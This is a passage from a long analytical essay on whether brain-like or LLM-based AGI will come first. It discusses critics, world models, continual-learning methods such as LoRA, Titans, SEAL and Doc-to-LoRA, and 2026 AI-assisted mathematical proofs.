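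Planning a rhyme doesn't require a critic either, because the model only has to represent "rabbit", not estimate how good the finished poem will be. It could learn this kind of planning from imitation alone. Human poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line, so a model that guesses the rhyme early will predict the middle of the line better.

Researchers could look for a critic inside a language model by training a probe on activations from halfway through mathematical answers to predict which answers will be correct. An accurate probe might only have detected which problems are easy, so the researchers would also need to test whether lowering the model's estimate makes it abandon its approach and whether raising it makes it persist.

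A prediction-error signal would instead respond when an approach goes better or worse than the model predicted. To work as a learning signal, it would also have to change the estimates the model uses later in the session.

### A proof that capable agents contain world models

Probes and interventions test one network at a time, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent is good enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, its choices contain an approximate world model, however it was trained. They define a world model as the probability that each action in each state will lead to each possible next state.

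Their proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 35% of the time, and an observer wants to infer that figure from the robot's behaviour. The observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most 6 times in 20 pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open more than 6 times. The red option succeeds 42% of the time and the blue option 58%, so a robot that knows how often the door opens presses blue.

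The observer then changes the limit from 6 to 7. Now the red option has a 60% chance, and the robot presses red. From this switch, the observer learns that about 7 openings in 20 are typical, a rate of 0.35. By repeating this for every action and every possible result, the observer can reconstruct the whole environment from the robot's first choices, without watching what happens next.

The estimate is only as good as the agent. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

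√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence. The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. With P = 0.35 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.16 for goals with 21 sub-goals and 0.022 for goals with 1,001. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate models.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, sees the complete state, never chooses at random, and keeps its failure rate below the limit on every goal the proof uses. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents did not meet the last condition, because they failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the environment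 with a low average error.

Agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even when its choices give no information about the probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions. The extended theorem covers agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of the environment, as long as δ is below one half. Above that limit, an agent could toss a coin at every either-or choice, and its choices would carry no information.

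Cifuentes also points out that the result holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. After its first choice, the agent can move at random and still do as well as possible, because the goals have no deadline. It only has to work out which option is more likely to succeed. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem by knowing the right probabilities, without simulating the future step by step as MuZero does.

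Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem doesn't involve a critic. It can't be applied directly to a language model working in a company, because that environment keeps changing and is only partly observable. But if something similar holds in realistic environments, any AI that could run a company for years would need a world model, whichever algorithm it used. Having a world model would then be a poor criterion for separating brain-like AGI from LLM-based AGI.

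### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A network can also make very accurate predictions without learning the laws behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, including in solar systems it hadn't seen.

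The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, so they tested how it generalised from a small amount of new information. They gave it 1% of the gravitational forces in our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest, which it did badly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to find the formula that best described its answers. In Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them:

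F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

The program found a different, incorrect formula for each of five sets of solar systems. One formula, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), leaves out the distance and one of the masses. When the researchers gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

The researchers found a similar pattern in networks trained on moves from many games of the board game Othello. These networks usually predicted legal moves. But when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, its version often had some pieces wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The network had apparently learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict the next move.

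*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At first, the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones. It never learned an accurate map of space, so it couldn't calculate distances or forces reliably.

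Liu and colleagues gave their network exact coordinates instead, and added noise during training to make it more stable. With the last 100 positions in its context, the network represented the shape of each orbit's ellipse almost perfectly and the gravitational force less well. With only the last two positions, it represented the force better than the shape. Liu and colleagues compare the long-context network to Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the short-context network to Newton, who explained them by a force. The long-context network predicted orbits more accurately, so training for better prediction would not favor Newton's approach.

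This makes the original result weaker evidence about transformers in general. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes. Probes can show that a network contains information about forces, but not that it would apply Newton's law to a new task. Vafa and colleagues' test is closer to what people usually mean by understanding.

The orbit results don't contradict the theorem, because the orbit network only predicts and has no goals or actions. It might also qualify as a world model in the sense that it can predict what happens next, which is closer to Richens and colleagues' definition than to Vafa and colleagues'. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and lists video generators and learned simulators among the things it can refer to. It adds that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment.

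MuZero's world model is also incomplete by design. Its hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't help to predict policy, value and reward, much as the Othello network left out differences between boards with the same legal moves. If Byrnes's criterion required a full and accurate model of the environment, it might exclude MuZero, which he treats as a central example of actor-critic model-based RL. An incomplete world model is therefore not a good reason to exclude language models.

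### Arguments over the label

Some people already describe language models as model-based RL. In an online argument about whether RL-trained systems pursue reward, one commenter wrote that OpenAI had used PPO on small networks before moving to "model-based RL using Transformer LLMs". The commenter sees model-free learning as only a first step, because a simple learning process can produce a more sophisticated one. Evolution, for example, produced animals that learn within their lifetimes, some of them by building models of the world. On this view, model-free training could also produce a model-based system.

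The label arguably fits a language model that works as an agent. Pretraining teaches it to predict the results of running programs as well as what people write, and RL then changes which actions it chooses. But a language model can choose its next token without first predicting what that choice will lead to, so having both abilities doesn't show that it uses its predictions to choose.

People also disagree about what counts as RL. In another discussion, Byrnes cited someone who sees RL as a way of stating problems, one that fits almost any task. Even pretraining can be described as RL if each token counts as an action and the reward depends on how well the model predicted the text. Byrnes also cited a standard textbook that suggests RL might encompass all of AI. Someone else wanted to exclude model-based RL, arguing that a definition broad enough to include it would be almost useless.

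Byrnes disagreed with both. He considers model-based and model-free RL equally central examples of RL. In each, some outputs are better than others, but nobody can tell the system what the ideal output would have been, even afterwards, so it has to try things out and use what works. Pretraining a language model doesn't qualify, because the text always supplies the correct next token.

He also thinks that algorithms within the category can differ greatly in how predictable they are. We can guess roughly how a pretrained model will continue an ordinary web page, but we can learn little about MuZero's chess strategy from its source code, except that it will try to win. Another participant replied that the amount of freedom training leaves to find unexpected solutions matters, whatever the method is called. MuZero has more of this freedom than preference training gives a language model, but the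 structure of its games still restricts it. Byrnes answered that a system could be structured enough to learn efficiently and still surprise its designers. His example was human civilisation, since nobody could have predicted nuclear weapons from the brain's architecture.

Despite their disagreement, both sides think that the label "RL" is less informative than the details of how a system learns and how much its training constrains it. Calling a language model "model-based RL" therefore doesn't make it similar to MuZero or to a brain.

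### Which reading language models meet

Language models trained with RLVR meet the weak reading of the criterion. They have learned from rewards, and in their written reasoning they can consider where an approach will lead before choosing it.

The evidence for the strong reading's separate requirements is uneven. Claude's rhyming comes closest to meeting the requirement for prediction, since changing the word it was planning changed the line it wrote. But a planned word is a target, which is less than a prediction of what an action will cause. The rhyme experiments also provide no evidence of a critic, which the strong reading requires.

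The Sokoban agent learned to plan without a separate planner. A language model could similarly have learned, without a separate critic in its code, to estimate how well its answer is going and to change its approach when the estimate falls. If it had, it would pass the test that Byrnes calls the "biggest single thing", even though its abilities began with imitation.

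## Language models whose weights change during use

Byrnes's argument that a language model can't build one new subject on another applies only to models with frozen weights, so developers could get around it by letting the weights change during use. The simplest way would be to keep training the model on whatever it processes, but this tends to destroy what the model learned earlier.

### Catastrophic forgetting

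Catastrophic forgetting, as *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) defines it, is a sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks after a model trains on later ones. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Take a tiny network with two weights, which computes

answer = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the network has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2, and both weights are 1. It is then trained to give 3 for (1, 0). It currently outputs 1, so training raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ alone, because w₂ had no effect on that output. The network now gets the new example right but outputs 4 for the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would have fit both examples, so the network was large enough to learn both, but training on the new example alone did not move w₂ toward −1.

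Alternating between the two lessons would find those weights. This remedy is called replay, and developers use it when they mix old data with new. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) groups replay with methods that change the direction of each update, penalise changes to existing weights, or put new material in separate weights.

Researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in toy networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and some evidence suggests that larger language models suffer more from it. People forget too, but usually gradually. One explanation is that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that barely overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly.

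The most popular way to add separate weights is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes a layer's weight matrix, W, and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, which are the only part that training changes:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Transformer compares LoRA to a sticky note in a cookbook, and says that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes.

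To measure forgetting, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught twenty invented facts to a model with 4 billion weights. One was that Zorvathine, an imaginary metal, melts when cooled below −10°C. They trained a LoRA patch for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting the next. Afterwards they asked the model questions such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

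When the training data repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the final model's accuracy on questions about the first nineteen facts was only 1%. With 24 varied examples of each fact, it was 46%. The improvement came from how the researchers taught the later facts. In another experiment, they taught the model one fact and then ten more. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the first by about 38 percentage points, whereas using them for the first fact made no clear difference.

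The model sometimes retained facts it could no longer use to answer questions. Learning a fact raised the log probability that the model gave to the sentence stating it. In 54 cases, the model later failed every question about a fact, but a median of 69% of that increase remained.

Even 46% is a poor score for nineteen short facts, which, unlike the ideas in linear algebra, don't depend on one another. The unaltered model scored 91% when the relevant fact was in its prompt, though its answers were marked more leniently.

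### Memory that changes as the model reads

*Titans*, a paper by Google researchers (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), describes a language model in which part of the network is designed to change during use. The model combines attention over a limited stretch of text with a small neural network that serves as long-term memory. As the model reads, it trains this memory to map keys to values, the same kinds of quantities that attention uses. The rest of the model stays frozen.

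Each update depends on how surprising the new text is. The measure of surprise is the slope of the memory's error, so a pair that the memory already reproduces well changes it very little. With M for the memory's weights and S for the update, the rule is

Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ × slope

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here θ sets how strongly the new text changes the memory, and η sets how much of the previous update carries over. The carry-over is meant to help the memory also store information that follows a big surprise. A separate decay term fades old contents to make room for new ones.

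Suppose the memory has a single weight, m, which starts at 0 and should turn a key of 1 into a value of 2. Its squared error is (m − 2)², which has a slope of −4 at m = 0. If θ is 0.25 and nothing carries over, m rises to 1. When the same pair comes up again, the slope is −2, and m rises by half as much, to 1.5.

Training also produces the memory's method of learning. Pretraining adjusts the whole model so that these small updates store useful information, much as slow learning in Wang and colleagues' model of the prefrontal cortex produced a faster kind of learning. According to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a version fine-tuned for a difficult test stayed above 90% accuracy when combining facts scattered through a million tokens. But the largest Titans model had only 760 million weights. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the results were hard to reproduce because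 the original team released no code and left several design choices unclear.

Titans mainly extends how much of one long text a model can use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) aims more directly at learning that lasts. It compares current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. In a standard transformer, attention adapts to every token and the other weights never change after training. The paper's design, Hope, adds a chain of blocks that update at different intervals between these two extremes. The fast blocks pick up new material, and the slow ones preserve older knowledge and can help restore what the fast ones lose.

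In one experiment, a model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost most of its Manchu after moving on to Kalamang. When its weights were updated at three different speeds, it did nearly as well as when it learned one language alone. The researchers made this model by replacing blocks in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and training it further.

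The translation result shows the kind of retention that continual learning needs, but only for two languages, neither of which depends on the other. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He thinks human-level learning would also require a system to collect its own training data and work out what problem it is trying to solve. Behrouz also doubts that his methods are enough.

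### Models that write their own training data

Test-time training changes the weights temporarily to suit a single input. To solve a visual puzzle, for example, a program can rotate and flip the puzzle's few worked examples to make more, train the model on the results, and then run the model on the puzzle itself. If the program then restores the old weights, the model keeps none of what it learned, so the method meets only the weak reading of the continual-learning criterion.

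Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built SEAL, a system that makes lasting changes to a model's weights and has the model write its own training data. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes out some implications, and a program trains a LoRA adapter on them. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop uses its score as a reward for RL, which makes the model more likely to write the kinds of implications that led to good scores.

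They tested SEAL on passages from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, using a model with 7 billion weights.

| Training material for each passage | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own implications, before RL | 39.7% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own implications, after RL | 47.0% |

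Training on the passage alone hardly helped. O'Neill and colleagues found something similar with repeated sentences. In both studies, the model learned much more when the training text presented the same information in several forms.

SEAL also let the model choose how to vary the examples and how long to train on visual puzzles. The model succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before RL and none with in-context learning. But the model was small, and Zweiger and colleagues tested it on only eight puzzles, which they chose because test-time training could solve them.

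Unlike the notes Byrnes and the commenter argued about, SEAL's notes become weight changes, so the next pass starts from a different model. SEAL could in principle read chapter one, update itself and then handle chapter two more easily, but nobody tested that. When the researchers updated it on a series of unrelated passages, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined. SEAL also needs someone to supply questions with known answers, and checking each set of implications takes 30 to 45 seconds.

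### Turning a document into a weight patch

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) made weight updates much faster by training a second network to produce them. It builds on context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a document as a copy of it does when given the document. Context distillation puts the document's contents into the weights, but it requires a separate training run for every document.

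Doc-to-LoRA learns to predict the result of that training. The base model reads the document, and a second network, called a hypernetwork, converts the resulting activations into the matrices A and B of a LoRA patch. After training on a large collection of documents and questions, the hypernetwork can produce a patch for an unfamiliar document in less than a second.

In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in a long text, made a patch from the text, and asked the patched model for the number without showing the text again. The base model could process only about 8,000 tokens at once. The patched model answered almost perfectly for texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, although the hypernetwork had trained on texts of no more than 256 tokens. On SQuAD, patched models reached 82.5% of the score of a model that was given the passage.

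*Internalizer* (2026) scaled the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With a patch for an unseen document, the model's top prediction for each next token in that document was correct 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points better than without the patch. This accuracy measures how well the model can reproduce a text. The paper presents the method as a basis for further work rather than a finished product.

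A commenter cited Doc-to-LoRA to Byrnes as a sign that language models were catching up with people. Byrnes thought the ideas were cool but didn't count them as real continual learning. His view gets some support from how the patches work. The hypernetwork learns to copy the answers the same model gives with the document in its context, so a patch shouldn't be expected to contain more understanding than the model gets by reading. If a model couldn't make sense of a linear algebra textbook, a patch that matched its confused answers wouldn't help.

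The patches could still matter if they accumulated. A model that had absorbed the definition of a matrix might understand the next page better, and a patch made from that reading might prepare it for the page after. The experiments tested recall of documents the base model could already understand, so they don't show whether this would happen. Byrnes accepts that some system of this kind might work. He adds that the learning would then come from the program that gathers data and keeps updating the weights, not from imitation.

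### Different kinds of change

The experiments so far used different models and tests, so their scores can't show which method is best. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same 8-billion-weight model, Qwen3-8B. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, leave the weights alone and rewrite the model's instructions or a file of advice. Self-distillation trains the weights on new material while keeping the model close to its previous version, and GRPO trains them using rewards. The other four were ordinary fine-tuning, a second form of self-distillation and two ways of compressing context.

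They applied these methods to three kinds of change that came from outside the model.

| What changes | Test | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Using tools, then financial questions, then biology | Self-distillation finished at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA improved greatly on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Particular facts | Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 | GRPO learned some new facts without damaging the old ones | Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
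| Gradual trends | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years | GRPO and the rewritten instructions got worse on future years |

Keeping a model close to its previous version protects old knowledge, which helps when the model moves to a new subject but causes problems when some of that knowledge is out of date. The researchers call the failure to replace old facts "catastrophic memorizing". GRPO has the opposite weakness. It adapts well when the reward is reliable, but share prices are so noisy that it often reinforces the wrong answer.

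A fourth test covered changes that the agent itself causes. In a simulated Gmail account, for example, the agent might have to create a label, rename it and apply it to a message. Giving a larger model a file of advice from earlier attempts raised its success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model never completed a task of more than one step until the researchers trained it on a stronger agent's successful attempts. It then completed 40% of three-step tasks, but only 6.7% of ten-step tasks.

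The researchers conclude that continual learning isn't a single ability, and they warn against treating the results as a ranking, since larger models or models that reason in writing might behave differently. This matters for Byrnes's criterion because a system could keep up with the news, remember a company's procedures and still be unable to develop a new field. Progress on one of these doesn't automatically count as progress on the others. The Gmail test comes closest to cumulative learning, because each step depends on the last, but ten clicks in an email program involve far less learning than a course in mathematics.

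### What products do

Most products keep the weights frozen and manage the text the model receives. Transformer explained in January 2026 that when Claude seems to remember someone, it is consulting a separate store of notes. ChatGPT has a similar feature. Coding agents read a file of instructions at the start of each session, and when the context window fills up, they replace their record of the work with a summary. Other software uses retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a database and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Context windows have also grown, and several models can take in one or two million tokens.

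As of December 2026, no leading developer appears to have released a general-purpose model that updates its own weights during use, although the clearest public accounts date from early in the year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Weights do change between uses. Developers release new models every few months, and Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA.

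Developers have practical reasons to be cautious about changing a model's weights during use. Processing many users' requests together with one set of weights saves money, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that separate weights for each user would make this much harder. Hostile users could also teach such a model to behave badly. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before release might no longer apply once a model starts to change.

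### Can notes and new models do the job?

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes will be enough for most practical purposes. After each task, a model would write a few short memories to keep permanently in its context and longer documentation to look up when needed. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens and the current task needs half of them. Ten tasks a day, with 1,000 tokens of memories each, would fill the other half in 50 days. If the model could condense each day's lessons into 1,000 tokens, filling that half would take 500 days.

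Current models aren't very good at writing notes for later copies of themselves, because a model has to work out what it has learned that a fresh copy wouldn't know. The essay suggests training them with RL, rewarding a model when its notes help later copies do better. Lambert also expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

The evidence favours storing isolated facts in notes rather than in the weights. O'Neill and colleagues' model used a fact far more reliably when it was in the prompt than when it was in the weights. The evidence is less clear for skills. In the July 2026 comparison, rewriting the instructions often helped with the current task and then hurt performance on later ones. Notes also don't resolve Byrnes's main objection, because a model with frozen weights still has to understand them.

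New models might deal with that objection. In the essay, each new model inherits its predecessor's notes, improves them and continues the work, while ordinary training makes it more capable. A commenter suggested also publishing the notes online, where developers would collect them as training data, so that the next model would have the lessons in its weights. According to the essay, if new models arrived a day apart instead of months apart, the result would be practically identical to continual learning.

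This reasonably counts as learning by the whole succession of models, even if no single model does it. Human science also outlives individual scientists, who pass it on through books and teaching. The difference is that people currently choose much of the models' data, design their training and decide when a new model is ready, so some of the succession's progress is due to them.

### The sealed box

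Byrnes has a thought experiment that removes this outside help. A group of AIs runs for a simulated century in a box that nothing new can enter. The test is whether they develop whole new fields of science in that time. Humanity has already passed a test like this. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to pass too, but thinks today's language models would run out of ideas that build on one another.

The test measures cumulative learning better than an exam does, because the AIs can't succeed by remembering what people have already discovered. But it is impractical for now, and its result would depend on what the box contains. If the AIs had only frozen weights and a shared library of notes, the test would show whether notes are enough for cumulative learning. If they could also train their successors, it would show whether learning can accumulate across a succession of models. Byrnes's arguments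 about frozen models give a reason to expect failure in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

### Mathematics proved by AI in 2026

The closest thing to evidence comes from mathematics, where AI solved a series of famous problems in 2026. According to De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the series began in May, when AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds more results.

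Three more results followed in November. A research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, on the third day of a run. Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the unsolved P versus NP problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution.

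Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The organisations responsible for Lean confirmed it by the next day (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Alpöge had said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but he later admitted that this was a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The real figure is about 60,000, and he suspects that most of it is unnecessary.

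For Byrnes's argument, the important question is whether the proof needed new concepts. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a problem like this would probably require a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. The neuroscientist Zador, who argued that animals inherit much of their ability, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He compares Claude's approach to that of the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov by searching further ahead than any person could.

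Tao's other possibility, a new connection, may fit better. Alpöge says the proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem. That argument relies on a property called multiplicity, which is hard to find among the whole numbers. Alpöge had seen how to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, one of them new and surprising, and Claude worked out how to imitate multiplicity with a very long chain of operations called theta lifts. By this account, the proof adapted an old argument but relied on at least one new idea, so it was more than a rearrangement of familiar steps.

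Experiments on small models suggested that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has, but only in chains of a few steps. The Riemann proof, in which each Lean step depends on earlier ones, shows that a leading system can combine skills in much longer chains. This weakens any claim that language models can't build long structures of dependent ideas.

It doesn't establish that Claude learned in the sense of Byrnes's linear-algebra test. The proof could have grown while the model's understanding stayed the same, with Lean recording what was already established. Claude also began with most published mathematics, and Alpöge set the direction and worked with it for months. The sealed box would allow neither that prior knowledge nor that human help. Three days spent on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture are also far less than the simulated century.

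The proof may contain useful concepts that nobody has recognised. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Their argument is about the purpose of mathematics and doesn't reduce what the system achieved. A proof that people can't follow could still contain ideas that another AI could use.

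Lean records which results each step of a proof relies on, so researchers could use it to look for such ideas. They could pick out definitions in the Riemann proof that were missing from earlier mathematics and count how many later steps use them. They could then give the most used definitions to a fresh copy of the model and see whether it solves problems it couldn't solve without them. If new definitions kept leading to further new definitions, with no mathematician choosing among them, that would be much stronger evidence of cumulative learning than a proof of another famous theorem.

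## Whether "which comes first" can be answered

Asking which kind of AGI will come first assumes that people will recognise AGI when it arrives and agree on which kind it is. They already disagree about whether it has arrived. If Jensen Huang was right in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, then LLM-based AGI came first. Byrnes's standard is an AI that can found a company and run it for years without help, and by that standard neither kind exists yet. Even if everyone accepted his standard, they might disagree about which kind of AGI the first system to meet it was, because there are at least four sensible ways to classify one.

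### Four ways to sort an AGI

One way is to check, as Byrnes does, whether the algorithm is an actor-critic system that plans with a world model. But this may not be enough to identify the system he has in mind. In a 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes said the next kind of AI won't need a fancier form of RL. He expects "mundane RL built on a better learning algorithm and world model". He wouldn't go into detail, because he doesn't think the world is ready for such a system. His caution is reasonable, but it means nobody else can check whether a new AI contains the part he expects to be new.

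Someone interested in the history of technology might classify AGI by ancestry instead. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* draws the history of AI as an evolutionary tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, transformers in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and written reasoning in 2024. Today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor, and the essay's question is how recent an ancestor they will share with AGI. LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not LLMs, which would put the split at about 2017. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of LLMs, expects deep learning to be combined with something else. Ancestry is therefore a matter of degree, and it is messier in AI than in animals because engineers can combine parts from distant branches.

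Byrnes's more recent writing emphasises where a system's competence comes from. When Liron suggested that current AI was already surprisingly brain-like, Byrnes answered that what an AI can do and where it gets its abilities are separate questions. A person and a language model might both solve a problem, the person by figuring it out and the model by using a method it has more or less learned already. Anyone who only wants the answer can ignore this difference unless nobody has solved anything like the problem before.

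A safety researcher might care most about how to make the system safe. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, points out that many current methods assume a single base model that doesn't change. Brain-like AGI would need a different approach. Byrnes's *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety* says the source code of such a system has a slot for a reward function, and the system's desires would come directly or indirectly from whatever programmers put there.

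### Five possible systems

The table applies these four tests to five systems that might become the first AGI. In the second column, "brain-like" means the system belongs to Byrnes's category of actor-critic model-based RL.

| System | Algorithm | Line of descent | Source of competence | How to make it safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM with notes | LLM | LLM | Mostly imitation | Current LLM methods, plus checks on the notes |
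| An LLM retrained nightly on its own experience | LLM with an added learning loop | LLM | Imitation at first, then increasingly its own experience | LLM methods, repeated as the weights change |
| An LLM whose RL far outweighs its pretraining | LLM, unless it has developed a critic and planning internally | LLM | Depends on how one measures it | LLM methods, plus rewards without loopholes |
| A MuZero-like agent started from LLM weights | Brain-like | Both | Imitation at first, then reward | A safe reward function, plus any values that survive from pretraining |
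| An agent trained from random weights with a programmed reward | Brain-like, if it has a critic and plans with a world model | Deep learning, but not LLMs | Reward | A safe reward function |

The four tests agree on the LLM with notes and on the agent trained from random weights, as long as that agent has the right algorithm. They give conflicting results for every system in between.

The MuZero-like agent is the hardest to classify. If it became the first AI to run a company, a historian could credit LLMs because its weights came from one, while an engineer could call it brain-like because it would choose actions through a search guided by a critic. It also meets only one of Byrnes's two tests, since it uses actor-critic planning but depends on imitative learning.

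The LLM that trains every night would change category without anyone redesigning it. Suppose its developers pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens, and it now trains on 20 billion tokens of its own experience each night. After 1,000 nights, its own experience would make up half of everything it has trained on. After 9,000 nights, or about 25 years, the share would be 90%. It might become able to run a company along the way, but there would be no particular night on which it stopped being an LLM-based system.

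For the LLM trained with a lot of RL, the answer depends on whether "outweighs" refers to computing power or to how much the model learns.

### Is the question badly posed?

These disagreements suggest that "which comes first" may not have an answer. Most of the features on Byrnes's list come in degrees, so a system can have a little continual learning or a lot. Hybrids also seem likely, because companies that have spent billions on LLMs will probably try adding a missing component before they start again from random weights.

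The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge raise a more radical objection, that brains and deep learning already share their main principles. If they are right, LLMs are already brain-like in the respects that matter most, and the remaining differences are engineering details. Similarities between brain recordings and LLM activations give this view some support, though mostly for language.

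Byrnes rejects the idea that a new paradigm would be "just" another kind of machine learning. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he cites a 2020 study in which transformers and an older kind of recurrent network improved differently as computing power increased, although both were neural networks learning to predict text. He expects the next change of algorithm to make a much bigger difference. Elsewhere he says that calling two systems similar because both are AI is like calling a frogfish similar to a human because both are animals.

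Another reply is that a blurred border still leaves some cases clear. If an LLM with frozen weights and a file of notes became the first AI to run a company, Byrnes would have been wrong about what LLMs can do, whichever test he used. If an agent that had started from random weights did it first, people who expect LLMs to get there first would have been just as clearly wrong. So the question may have an answer, depending on what arrives. An LLM with notes is a realistic candidate, because most current products already work that way.

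Byrnes could also object to counting features, because how they work together is more important. He told Liron that inventing a heat-resistant tile for spacecraft would not have improved aeroplanes and might have seemed useless. In the same way, research towards brain-like AGI might look worthless until all the parts are in place. This is a good reason not to declare the division over as soon as LLMs gain one more feature. The argument is less helpful for classifying a hybrid, because it leaves open which parts are needed and how they should fit together.

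### What the history of flight suggests

Byrnes's own analogy shows how a question like this can fail to have a clear answer. Suppose three people had each bet in 1870 on one of his three guesses, that future aircraft would be like birds, like airships or like neither. In 1903, all three could reasonably have claimed to have won. The first could point to the wings of the Wright brothers' plane, the second to its propellers, and the third to the features that neither birds nor airships had.

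They could have avoided the argument by betting on something narrower, such as whether the machine would be heavier than air or whether its wings would flap. They would also have needed to agree on what counted as success. If any powered flight with a person on board was enough, Henri Giffard had already succeeded in 1852 with a steam-powered airship.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses the same comparison to argue about how much of the brain engineers would need to understand. It says evolution tends to produce complex, efficient and mysterious designs even when simple, inefficient ones would be good enough for human purposes. An aeroplane has wings but no feathers, and an AGI might similarly use the brain's most important trick without most of the rest. Even an AGI that clearly confirmed Byrnes's prediction could therefore resemble a brain only slightly.

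Liron proposed a different analogy, which Byrnes liked. In it, LLMs are like aeroplanes, which fly well but need air to hold them up, and the next kind of AI will be like a rocket. The analogy provides a way to tell the two apart, because only the rocket keeps working outside the atmosphere. It also handles hybrids quite well. Some rockets launch from under an aeroplane's wing, but people still call them rockets because the aeroplane can't take them into space.

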